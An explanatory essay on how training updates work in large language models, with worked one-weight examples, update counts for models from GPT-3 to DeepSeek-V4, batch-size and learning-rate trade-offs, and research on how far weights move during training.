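# Training scale and human intuition: how to reason about very large numbers of parameter updates

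## What is being asked, and what happens in one training update?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. In training, a computer runs a stretch of existing text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. It repeats this with other text hundreds of thousands of times. The text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

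From this pairing of a huge scale and a simple step, people argue in opposite directions. Some conclude that such a process could learn anything. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that humanity had found an algorithm that could "really, truly learn any distribution of data", a line that VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* quotes. A darker version appears in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes training code as "automated machinery for tweaking trillions of numbers trillions of times", and argues that engineers can know this machinery well while knowing very little about the workings of what it produces. (The second "trillions" fits the count of tokens, not the far smaller count of updates.)

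Others see the same process as only repeated next-word prediction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes and then examines this deflationary view, which holds that the training task is so rudimentary that the simplest explanation of a model's competence is superficial statistics without understanding. Quartz reports a similar position from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who doubts that more data and bigger models will solve the problem. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the dispute to much older disagreements about what language and cognition are, which may explain why new test results rarely end it.

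Both arguments reach their conclusions too quickly. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) counters the idea that size is enough by listing other conditions that must hold. The data must contain ever rarer and harder patterns for a bigger model to pick up, yet remain learnable. The architecture must be able to express the functions that generated the data, and the optimizer must stay stable.

The deflationary argument relies on the word "just". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this habit "Justaism": critics label a model "just" a simple thing without specifying the capacity it lacks. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that the same reasoning would make a model only a number cruncher, so anyone who finds that description too crude needs a reason to stop at tokens. *Next-Token Predictor Is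 An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the reduction confuses the process that shaped a system with the system itself. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either.

These replies rebut an inference, but they don't establish what any particular model contains. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, another page from the companion site, makes an argument that needs the same caution. Its example is a transcript, somewhere online, in which a physics professor answers a student's new question. A model that could predict the answer in advance would have to reason about physics as well as the professor does. That conditional claim seems right, but whether training produces such a model depends on what the updates do.

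### Three meanings of "beyond intuition"

People who call training "beyond intuition" may mean that nobody can picture the quantities, that nobody can follow the steps, or that nobody can foresee the result. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

3Blue1Brown's lesson *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* uses a network with 13,002 weights that reads handwritten digits. Training even this small network is a walk through a space of 13,002 dimensions, which is impossible to visualize. The lesson instead suggests thinking of a list with 13,002 entries, each giving the direction to nudge one weight and how much that nudge matters. We can understand such a list, so being unable to picture the space is not a great obstacle to understanding.

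Following the steps is harder because each update changes so many numbers. Someone who read out the weight changes from one update of the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, at one per second, would need about 50,000 years. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a run, and it attributes the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote software that adds numbers in a fixed order, so that a repeated computation gives the same result to the last bit. *DeepSeek-V4* recommends this for tracing the causes of sudden jumps in the loss.

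Predicting the result is a different problem. A child can follow every step of the rule "halve an even number; triple an odd one and add 1". The sequence reaches 1 in ten steps from 26, but from 27 it climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps, a difference that isn't apparent from the starting numbers. A tank of gas is the opposite case, because nobody can follow its molecules but engineers routinely predict its pressure. Simon and colleagues hope for a similar theory of training that predicts coarse averages, not individual weights.

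### From text to a corrected weight

Karpathy's *microgpt* fits the whole procedure into about 200 lines of code. It trains a tiny language model on a list of people's names, using only the basic Python language. The model has 4,192 parameters. Its 27 tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name.

At each position in a name, the model uses the letters so far to compute 27 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and equal probabilities for all 27 tokens give 3.30. The program averages the loss over all positions in the name.

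Next the computer calculates the gradient, which lists, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It gets every entry by working backward once through the calculation that produced the loss, using the chain rule of calculus. Trying each parameter in turn would take more than a trillion trials per update for a model of DeepSeek's size. *Why does gradient descent matter?* describes tweaking numbers "by trial and error", which is misleading here because the direction of each step is calculated, even though nobody knows beforehand what the finished model will be like.

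The simplest rule for using the gradient is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

The minus sign is there because the gradient points toward higher loss. The learning rate is a setting, usually a small number, that controls how far the weights move. Applying the rule once to all the weights is called an update, or step. Karpathy's program makes 1,000 updates, each using one name.

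### A model with one weight

The rule is easiest to check on a model small enough to work through by hand. The model here is y = wx, with a single weight w that starts at 1. The only training example has x = 2 and y = 6, so the correct weight is 3. The the training procedure gets information about the correct weight only through the loss, which here is squared error because it makes the arithmetic easy.

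With w = 1, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 4² = 16. The gradient of (wx − 6)² with respect to w is 2x(wx − 6), which is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The negative sign means that raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 1 − 0.01 × (−16) = 1.16. The prediction rises to 2.32 and the loss falls to about 13.5.

| Updates made | Weight | Prediction | Error | Loss |
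|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 4.000 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 1.160 | 2.320 | 3.680 | 13.54 |
| 2 | 1.307 | 2.614 | 3.386 | 11.46 |
| 10 | 2.131 | 4.262 | 1.738 | 3.02 |
| 50 | 2.969 | 5.938 | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 2.9995 | 5.9990 | 0.00096 | 0.0000009 |

Each update multiplies the error by 1 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.92, so it removes only 8% of the error. A hundred updates bring the error below 0.001 because each one starts where the last ended and moves the prediction in the same direction. The steps also shrink even though the learning rate stays fixed, because the gradient approaches zero as the prediction approaches 6.

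The factor 1 − 8 × (learning rate) also shows that whether repeated updates converge depends on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.125, the factor is zero, and one update lands exactly on the answer. At 0.25, it is −1, so the weight alternates between 1 and 5 forever. At 0.3, it is −1.4, so the error grows by 40% with each update.

### What changes in a real model

In this example, a person can picture the quantities, follow the steps and predict the result. Real training departs from the example in ways that affect each of these abilities differently.

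Each entry of the gradient describes the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but an actual update changes all the weights at once. Suppose the model above had two weights multiplied together, y = abx, both starting at 1. The gradient is −16 for each, and both move to 1.16. Either change alone would raise the prediction by 0.32, but together they raise it by 0.69, slightly more than the sum of 0.64. The difference matters little with two weights, but with a trillion, interactions of this sort are a large part of why the course of training is hard to describe simply.

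Each update also uses different data. Engineers average the gradients over a batch of many examples and make one update from the average; the batches in *DeepSeek-V4* reach 94.4 million tokens. The average is a compromise between the examples. If we add a second example to the one-weight model, in which x is 1 and y should be 5, its gradient at w = 1 is −8. The average of the two gradients is −12, so the weight moves to 1.12 instead of 1.16. Repeated updates on this pair settle at w = 3.4, which is wrong for both examples, and more steps will not improve on it because a model of the form y = wx cannot fit both. In a real run the next batch contains new text, so a step that lowers the loss on one batch may raise it a little on another.

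Real training seldom applies the plain rule, either. An optimizer is the procedure that converts gradients into weight changes, and AdamW was for years the standard one for language models, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). Its core, Adam, is the optimizer in Karpathy's program. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first update that ratio is 1 or −1 regardless of the gradient's size, apart from a tiny correction that prevents division by zero. In the one-weight example, Adam would move w from 1 to 1.01, and it would do the same if the gradient were −0.016. In later updates, a weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by nearly the full step size, while one whose gradients keep changing sign hardly moves. The W in AdamW stands for weight decay,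 which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

A newer optimizer, Muon, has begun to replace Adam. Most of a language model's weights are in large rectangular tables, or matrices, and the gradient for each table is a matrix of the same shape. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) explains that Adam rescales the gradient entry by entry, whereas Muon treats the whole matrix as one object. The gradient matrix can be broken down into independent directions of change, some strong and some weak. Muon keeps the directions but gives them all about the same strength, so a weak but consistent signal gets about as large a step as a dominant one. *DeepSeek-V4* uses Muon for most of the model and AdamW for a few parts, such as the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model that followed a few months later, also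 combines the two. With either optimizer, the new weight is still the old weight minus the learning rate times something computed from gradients.

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and usually longest phase, in which the model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning continues with the same kind of update on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. Both DeepSeek models went through all three phases. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* concedes that "only next-word prediction" accurately describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2 and the first GPT-3. For current models, the phrase leaves out the phases in which updates depend on success at a task. Defenders of the deflationary view answer that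 these phases only add to a system that still works by prediction. The model does still produce one token at a time, but this fact about its output doesn't settle what computation selects each token.

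## How many updates does a large training run make?

Training makes one update per batch, so the number of updates in a pretraining run is the total number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens per batch. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which gives about 94,000 updates. The table repeats this calculation for five later models. The figures for the first four models come from technical reports by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot AI, and those for the last two come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4*. The three oldest models are now only of historical interest, but they show the trend.

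| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Tokens per batch | Division | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020, historical) | 175 billion (all) | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 million | 300 billion ÷ 3.2 million | 94,000 |
| PaLM (2022, historical) | 540 billion (all) | 0.78 trillion | 1, then 2, then 4 million | 52 billion ÷ 1.05 million + 136 billion ÷ 2.1 million + 587 billion ÷ 4.2 million | 255,000 |
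| Llama 3 405B (2024, historical) | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | mostly 8, then 16 million | 2.9 trillion ÷ 8 million + 12.7 trillion ÷ 16 million | 1.2 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 15.5 trillion ÷ 67 million | 231,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 121 billion (13 billion) | 25 trillion | 25.17 million | 25 trillion ÷ 25.17 million | 993,000 |
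| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million | 33 trillion ÷ 94.4 million | at least 350,000 |

Google and Meta raised the batch size during training, so the counts in those rows are sums over separate stages. DeepSeek also began with smaller batches but published only the maximum batch size, so the true count is somewhat above 350,000.

The last three models are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their weights are in many small subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a token passes through one expert that all tokens share and 6 of 384 others. The parameters used to process a given token are called active parameters, and they make up about 3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total.

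From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the amount of text grew 110-fold and the batches grew about 30-fold, so by this division the number of updates grew less than fourfold. (The smaller early batches may bring the true figure to about four.) Some recent runs made fewer updates than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that trained on 17 trillion tokens, in batches of 101 million and later 134 million. That is about 139,000 updates, little more than half as many as PaLM, on 22 times as much text.

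The update count alone is also a poor guide to how much text a model was trained on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models, made at least 424,000 updates on 32 trillion tokens. Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model, made almost exactly as many on 7.1 trillion tokens, according to the settings in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026).

The number of updates is the easiest quantity in the table to picture. A resting heart beats 350,000 times in about three and a half days. The count assumes a single unbroken sequence of updates, which real runs only approximate. When the loss jumped during the training of *DeepSeek-V4*, software restored a slightly earlier state of the model and continued training from there in a more stable mode, so some updates did not contribute to the final weights. NVIDIA's final base model is a weighted average of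 copies saved over 500 billion tokens, or about 20,000 updates.

### Multiplying updates by parameters

Multiplying updates by parameters gives a much larger number. If each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 350,000 updates changes 1.6 trillion weights, the run makes about 6 × 10¹⁷, or 600 quadrillion, changes to single weights. Each update changes these weights together, so the total does not count separate experiments, each with its own result. It would be wrong to conclude from this figure that such a search must find almost anything.

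Each update changes all the weights at once, so the results of earlier changes can influence later ones only about 350,000 times. Similarly, brightening a 12-megapixel photograph in ten stages changes pixels 120 million times but takes only ten decisions. The comparison is exaggerated because a gradient contains far more detail than a brightness setting, but it shows why the number of individual changes is not the number of trials.

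The changes can't be independent of each other, either, because the text doesn't contain enough information. The run makes about 17,000 weight changes for every token. The tokenizer of DeepSeek's previous model, which Liu and colleagues also used, has about 129,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 17 yes-or-no answers, or 17 bits. If the newer model's vocabulary is of similar size, each token supplies at most a thousandth of a bit per weight change. Nearly all of the changes must therefore be closely related to others.

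Some weights may get no signal at all. NVIDIA found that 7% of Nemotron 3 Super's parameters had gradients of exactly zero by the end of pretraining. It had trained the model mostly in a 4-bit number format, which rounds very small values to zero. When it switched a smaller model from this format back to a 16-bit one, the number of zero gradients returned to its usual level, but many gradients in the 16-bit format were smaller than a trillionth.

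A single update can draw on tens of millions of predictions, so thinking of the run as 350,000 small lessons would be just as misleading.

A better single measure of a run's size is the amount of arithmetic, which engineers estimate as 6 × active parameters × tokens. When a token passes through the model, each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to compute the gradient takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the estimate is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 31 times the figure for GPT-3. This leaves out some operations, such as the comparisons between tokens in a long text. Llama 3 405B has a quarter as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and trained on less than half as much text, but it needed about four times as many operations (3.8 × 10²⁵) because all of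 its parameters are active for every token.

### Trading updates against data

Engineers use large batches mainly to save time. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so updates must happen one after another, but thousands of chips can process the examples within a batch simultaneously. Sirovatka and colleagues trained Trinity Large on 2,048 chips, so a batch of 134 million tokens gave each chip an average of 65,536 tokens per update. A batch the size of GPT-3's, cut into the 8,192-token sequences used for Trinity Large, would contain only about 390 sequences, fewer than one for every five chips.

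Larger batches also give more accurate gradients, which helps up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the text, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the error. While the error is large, doubling the batch allows bigger steps and cuts the number of updates needed by almost half. Once the error is small, doubling the batch barely reduces the number of updates.

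OpenAI researchers proposed a formula for this trade in 2018, which Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, writes as

(K/K_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1.

Here K is the number of updates and D is the number of tokens a run needs to reach a chosen loss. K_min is the fewest updates that could reach that loss with unlimited data, and D_min is the fewest tokens that could reach it with unlimited updates. The critical batch size is D_min/K_min.

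Suppose that K_min is 10,000 updates and D_min is 10 billion tokens, so that the critical batch size is 1 million tokens. If the engineers accept 20,000 updates, K/K_min − 1 equals 1. Then D/D_min − 1 must also equal 1, and the run needs 20 billion tokens. At the critical batch size, both costs are twice their minimum. The same calculation for smaller and larger batches gives:

| Tokens per batch | Updates needed | Tokens needed |
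|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

Raising the batch size from 100,000 to 1 million tokens cuts the number of updates by 82% but requires 82% more text. Raising it again to 10 million cuts the remaining updates by only 45% and requires 5.5 times as much text as training with 1 million tokens per batch.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly at the Allen Institute for AI. They took saved copies of two of the institute's OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from various points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of what smaller batches achieved. In both models, the critical batch size started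 near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 17 million tokens. For GPT-3, OpenAI's engineers had used a shortcut that estimates the critical batch size from how much the gradients of different examples vary. On the OLMo models, this shortcut gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

If the critical batch size grows during training, it makes sense to start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues tested this by training OLMo 1B three times. Each run used 608 billion tokens, then 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. The update counts below are the number of tokens divided by the batch size.

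| Batch size | Updates | Saved | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million tokens throughout | 157,000 | – | 2.5486 |
| 4.2 million, doubled after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens | 89,000 | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 16.8 million tokens throughout | 39,000 | 75% | 2.5506 |

Growing batches gave the lowest loss, but only by 0.005 and with one run per schedule, and the small-batch run did slightly better on a set of question-answering tests. A safer conclusion is that about 68,000 of the small-batch run's updates were unnecessary. The experiment also covered only part of a normal run, since the original OLMo 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens.

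A more basic problem with the 2018 formula is that it implies smaller batches always need less data, which, as Schaipp points out, conflicts with experience of AdamW. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters, holding the learning rate constant after a short warmup, as many large runs now do for most of training. Early on, smaller batches reached a given loss with less text, as the formula predicts, but at lower losses, larger batches needed less text. The likely reason is that noisy gradients keep pushing the weights around at a constant learning rate, so the loss cannot fall further until something reduces the noise.

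The best schedule for the batch size therefore depends on the schedule for the learning rate. Li, Bu and Xu (2026) derive the relation mathematically in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*. If the learning rate is constant, the batch should start at half its average size and grow, slowly at first and then faster. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, a constant batch is best. The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl, which a language model's loss is not. Still, the resulting schedules made training 6 to 15% more efficient in their experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

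### How the best batch grows with the data

For a fixed amount of text, a larger batch means less noise but fewer updates, so the batch size that gives the lowest loss lies between the extremes. Schaipp found it by fitting a formula with a separate term for each effect to 246 results from small training runs. With D tokens of text, the best batch size is about 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. The number of updates is D divided by the batch size, so it grows as D^0.434. With ten times as much text, the best batch is 3.7 times as large, and the number of updates rises only 2.7 times.

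Applying this formula to trillions of tokens is a long extrapolation, but the batch sizes that companies chose provide a rough check. The last column below shows the formula's result for each model's amount of text.

| Model | Main optimizer | Largest batch used | Batch from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Adam | 3.2 million | 2.1 million |
| Llama 3 405B | AdamW | 16 million | 20 million |
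| Instella-MoE | AdamW | 17 million | 13 million |
| Nemotron 3 Super | AdamW | 25 million | 26 million |
| Kimi K2 | Muon | 67 million | 19 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Muon | 94 million | 30 million |
| Trinity Large | Muon | 134 million | 21 million |

The models trained with Adam or AdamW all used batch sizes within a factor of about 1.5 of what the formula gives, while the Muon models used batches three to six times larger than it gives. This fits a claim by Sirovatka and colleagues that Muon has a larger critical batch size, and Schaipp lists the choice of optimizer as one reason the formula may not carry over. With the formula's batch size, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have made about 1.1 million updates instead of about 350,000. The comparison does not prove that the larger batches were the best choice, because companies also pick batch sizes that keep their chips busy. Sirovatka and colleagues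 raised theirs partway through training for this reason.

The exponent is uncertain too. Schaipp fitted the formula to models far smaller than those in the table, all dense (with every parameter active) and trained with AdamW. A second collection of runs gave a slightly steeper increase in batch size, and the predicted losses were inaccurate for the largest and smallest amounts of text. Other researchers' estimates of the exponent range from 0.38 to 0.69. Ten times as much text would mean 4.1 times as many updates at the lowest estimate and 2.1 times as many at the highest. By all of these estimates, updates should grow much more slowly than data.

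The exact batch size also matters less than the formula might suggest. Schaipp estimates that the largest batch size that wastes at most 5% of the compute is about four times the smallest. Two teams could therefore train the same model on the same text, one with four times as many updates as the other, and end up with nearly the same loss.

### Fewer updates with less information

Reinforcement learning usually involves far fewer updates than pretraining. Liu and colleagues trained Instella-MoE to follow instructions with 1,400 reinforcement learning updates, about 1/300 as many as in its pretraining. For each update, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, or 512 answers in total. Each answer's score depended on whether it met requirements that a program can check. NVIDIA used larger batches in its main reinforcement learning stage, with 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, or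 4,096 answers per update. An earlier phase of Instella-MoE's training, which used pairs of better and worse answers, took about 440 updates.

Each attempt also supplies very little information, as John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argued in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). When a model learns from existing text, every token provides some information, so the total grows with the length of the text. A score at the end of an attempt provides a roughly fixed amount, however long the attempt was. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit on average, when the two outcomes are equally likely, and only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 99% of the time. It therefore makes sense to leave out tasks that are too easy, and NVIDIA's engineers removed prompts that the model already answered correctly every time.

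A rough calculation for Instella-MoE shows how large the difference can be. Its loss at the end of pretraining was about 1.7, or 2.5 bits per token, so a batch of 16.8 million tokens contained about 41 million bits that the model had failed to predict. With pass-or-fail scores, 512 attempts provide at most 512 bits, about 80,000 times less.

These figures measure the amount of information, not its usefulness. Much of the surprise in ordinary text comes from names, numbers and arbitrary choices of wording, whereas a score concerns the ability the engineers want to improve. The model also writes the answers itself. If it already uses a method occasionally, making it do so more often probably takes much less information than teaching it the method from scratch.

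Engineers can also get more information from each attempt. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage used for its previous model with on-policy distillation. Its engineers first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. The final model then generated its own answers, and the updates moved its probabilities for each next token toward those of the specialists. An answer of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 comparisons instead of a single score. Liu and colleagues used the same method on Instella-MoE after its 1,400 reinforcement learning updates, with the instruction-following model as one of two teacher models.

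## How far do hundreds of thousands of small updates move a network?

How far the weights move in a run depends on how well the updates agree in direction, as well as on how many there are. A person who takes 10,000 one-meter steps north ends up 10 kilometers away. If a coin toss decides whether each step goes north or south, the typical distance is only about 100 meters. Steps in the same direction produce drift, which grows in proportion to the number of steps, n. Steps in random directions mostly cancel, leaving diffusion, which grows only with the square root of n.

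The square root arises because each random step adds the same amount, on average, to the squared distance. Suppose a weight is a distance d from its starting point and moves by 1 in a random direction. The new distance is d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of their squares is d² + 1. After n steps the average squared distance is therefore n, so the typical distance is √n.

### One weight over 350,000 steps

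Suppose each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's roughly 350,000 updates moves a certain weight by 0.0002. This step size is realistic, because a full step with Adam is about as large as the learning rate, and *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) searched rates from 0.00008 to 0.002. If all the steps go in the same direction, the weight ends up 70 from where it started, but if their signs are random, it typically ends up only about 0.12 away.

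Both distances are large compared with the weight's starting value. Engineers choose random starting weights whose typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the layer's width. Simon and colleagues explain that this keeps the signals inside the network from vanishing or exploding. In a layer 7,000 units wide, the typical size is about 0.012. Pure diffusion would move the weight ten times that far, and pure drift almost 6,000 times.

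Most weights presumably fall between these extremes. The table adds a weight whose steps go one way 51% of the time and the other way 49%.

| Steps | Drift if all agree | Drift if 51% agree | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 350,000 | 70 | 1.4 | 0.12 |

The slight bias moves the weight a fifth as far as the noise does over 100 steps, which is too little to notice, but twelve times as far as the noise does over 350,000 steps. A network can therefore learn regularities over a long training run that are far too weak to see in any short stretch of updates.

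### How weight decay limits the distance

Weight decay changes these figures considerably. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting, which Zhou, Xing and their coauthors set to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0002, this decay multiplies the weight by 0.99998 at each update. About 37% of the starting value remains after 50,000 updates, and less than a thousandth remains after 350,000. Each update's contribution shrinks at the same rate, so the final weight depends mostly on the later part of training.

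Drift stops when the shrinkage cancels the step, at 0.00002 × w = 0.0002, or w = 10. For diffusion, each step adds 0.0002² to the average squared distance, while decay removes a fraction 0.00004 of that average. The two balance at a squared distance of 0.001, or a typical distance of about 0.03. The weight with a 51% bias settles near 0.2, which is still about six times the typical distance from diffusion.

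This calculation simplifies training by applying Adam's rule throughout, although DeepSeek trained most of its model with Muon. It also assumes that every step equals the full learning rate, but Zhou and colleagues found that AdamW's updates stayed near 0.2 times the learning rate over long periods and were similar in every layer. At that size, a typical weight could drift by at most about 14 without decay, or 2 with it.

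The measured updates are about as large as pure noise would make them. Adam averages recent gradients, and with the usual settings, gradients of constant size and random sign would produce steps of about 0.23 times the learning rate. The size of the updates doesn't prove that they are pure noise, because a 51% bias would hardly change it. The diffusion estimate of 0.12 still holds, because Adam spreads each gradient's effect over several steps without reducing the total.

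A more serious simplification is that the weight moves freely. In a real network, moving a weight too far usually raises the loss, and the next gradients push it back. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) suggests that where the loss is very flat, training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the plain update rule with random batches) resembles an unbiased random walk. Even there, the noise depends on the data, is stronger in some directions than in others, and changes as the weights change.

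### Why the learning rate falls during training

Large steps cover distance quickly, but they also keep the weights jittering at the end. For example, in the earlier one-weight model with two conflicting examples, the gradients at the compromise weight of 3.4 are 3.2 for one example and −3.2 for the other, so a procedure that picks one example at random for each update never settles.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight takes about 90 updates, on average, to cover 99% of the distance from 1 to 3.4, and then fluctuates around 3.4 by about 0.10. With a rate of 0.0001, the fluctuations shrink to 0.01, but covering the same distance takes about 9,200 updates. Starting with a high rate and lowering it later gives most of the benefit of both, a fast approach and small fluctuations.

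Most schedules therefore begin with a brief warmup and end with a decay. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over nearly the whole run, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant until near the end. If the rate in the 350,000-step example fell in a straight line to zero, then without weight decay the maximum drift would halve to 35 and the diffusion would drop to about 0.07.

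Li and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula for the loss. One term shrinks as the sum of all the learning rates grows, because that sum limits how far the weights can move. Other terms grow with the squares of the learning rates and represent the loss added by large, noisy steps. The formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss, but after a short early phase it closely matched the training curves of a language model with 1 billion parameters. Larger batches also reduce noise. But when Li and colleagues compared schedules with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, lowering the learning rate always gave a lower final loss than enlarging the batch.

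Longer runs also use lower peak learning rates. Li and colleagues make the peak inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, so a run with four times as many updates uses half the rate. Without weight decay, its maximum drift, which assumes every step moves a weight in the same direction, is only twice as large, and its diffusion is no larger.

### Large changes in output from tiny changes in weights

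How far the weights move is also a poor guide to how much a network's behavior has changed. Suppose an output is the weighted sum of 7,000 inputs, each about 1 in size. With random starting weights of about 0.012, the terms mostly cancel and the sum is typically around 1. Training can raise it by another 1 by moving every weight 1/7,000, or 0.00014, in whichever direction increases the sum. That is 1.2% of a typical weight and less than one step of 0.0002. These small changes add up because they all push the sum the same way, just as a single weight's steps add up when they all go in the same direction. The wider the layer, the less each weight has to move.

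According to Simon and colleagues, early studies of training in extremely wide networks found that the weights and internal signals barely changed, although the function the network computed changed substantially. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The mathematics is much simpler in this regime because the output depends almost linearly on the weight changes. The drawback is that a lazy network keeps its initial internal features and only learns to combine them differently.

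In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to produce new features. Simon and colleagues show that scaling down the network's output can bring this about, because the weights must then change more to compensate. They trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly moved, but when they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units. They compare the regimes to a material that bends elastically under a small force and deforms permanently under a larger one.

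A large pretraining run is unlikely to be lazy in this sense. With the settings in the one-weight example, weight decay alone would erase the starting values several times over. Fine-tuning may be different, since Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it is nearly linear in the weights. If so, very small weight changes after pretraining would not imply that the model's behavior had changed little.

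### Does learning happen in a tiny subspace?

A network with a million weights can move in a million independent directions, but training may use only a few. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) studied the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move in a given direction. In a network that sorts images into ten classes, about ten directions have much higher curvature than the rest. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lay in those ten.

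Gur-Ari and colleagues trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, including one with two hidden layers of 100 units (about 90,000 weights). The share of the gradient lying in the ten directions of highest curvature started low but soon rose almost to 100%. In other settings, they used a measure that takes less computation, the alignment between the gradient and the same gradient multiplied by the matrix of curvatures (the Hessian). It averaged 0.86 to 0.99, while a random direction would score near zero. The set of ten directions also changed little after about 100 steps. They suggested that learning "may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace".

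Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this suggestion in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained three small networks: a simple one on 5,000 digit images, a convolutional one on 5,000 photographs, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 1,000 sentences. They changed the update rule once more than 95% of the gradient's length, measured by a running average, lay in the high-curvature directions. When they kept only the part of each update in those directions, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they instead removed that part, which was most of the update, training went on as well as before. The networks still had plenty to learn when the rule changed, since the transformer classified only 69% of its training sentences correctly and the convolutional network 53% of its photographs.

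The explanation is that the loss is shaped like a steep valley with a gently sloping floor. Song and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²), which is lowest at x = 0 and y = 0. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, nearly all the remaining distance to the minimum is along y. But the gradient is 10 in the x direction and only 0.5 in the y direction, so it points almost entirely across the valley. Batch noise keeps pushing the weights slightly up the steep sides, and the gradient then mostly points back down. When Song and colleagues replaced random batches with the full dataset, the gradient's alignment with the high-curvature directions disappeared almost immediately, and it returned when they switched back.

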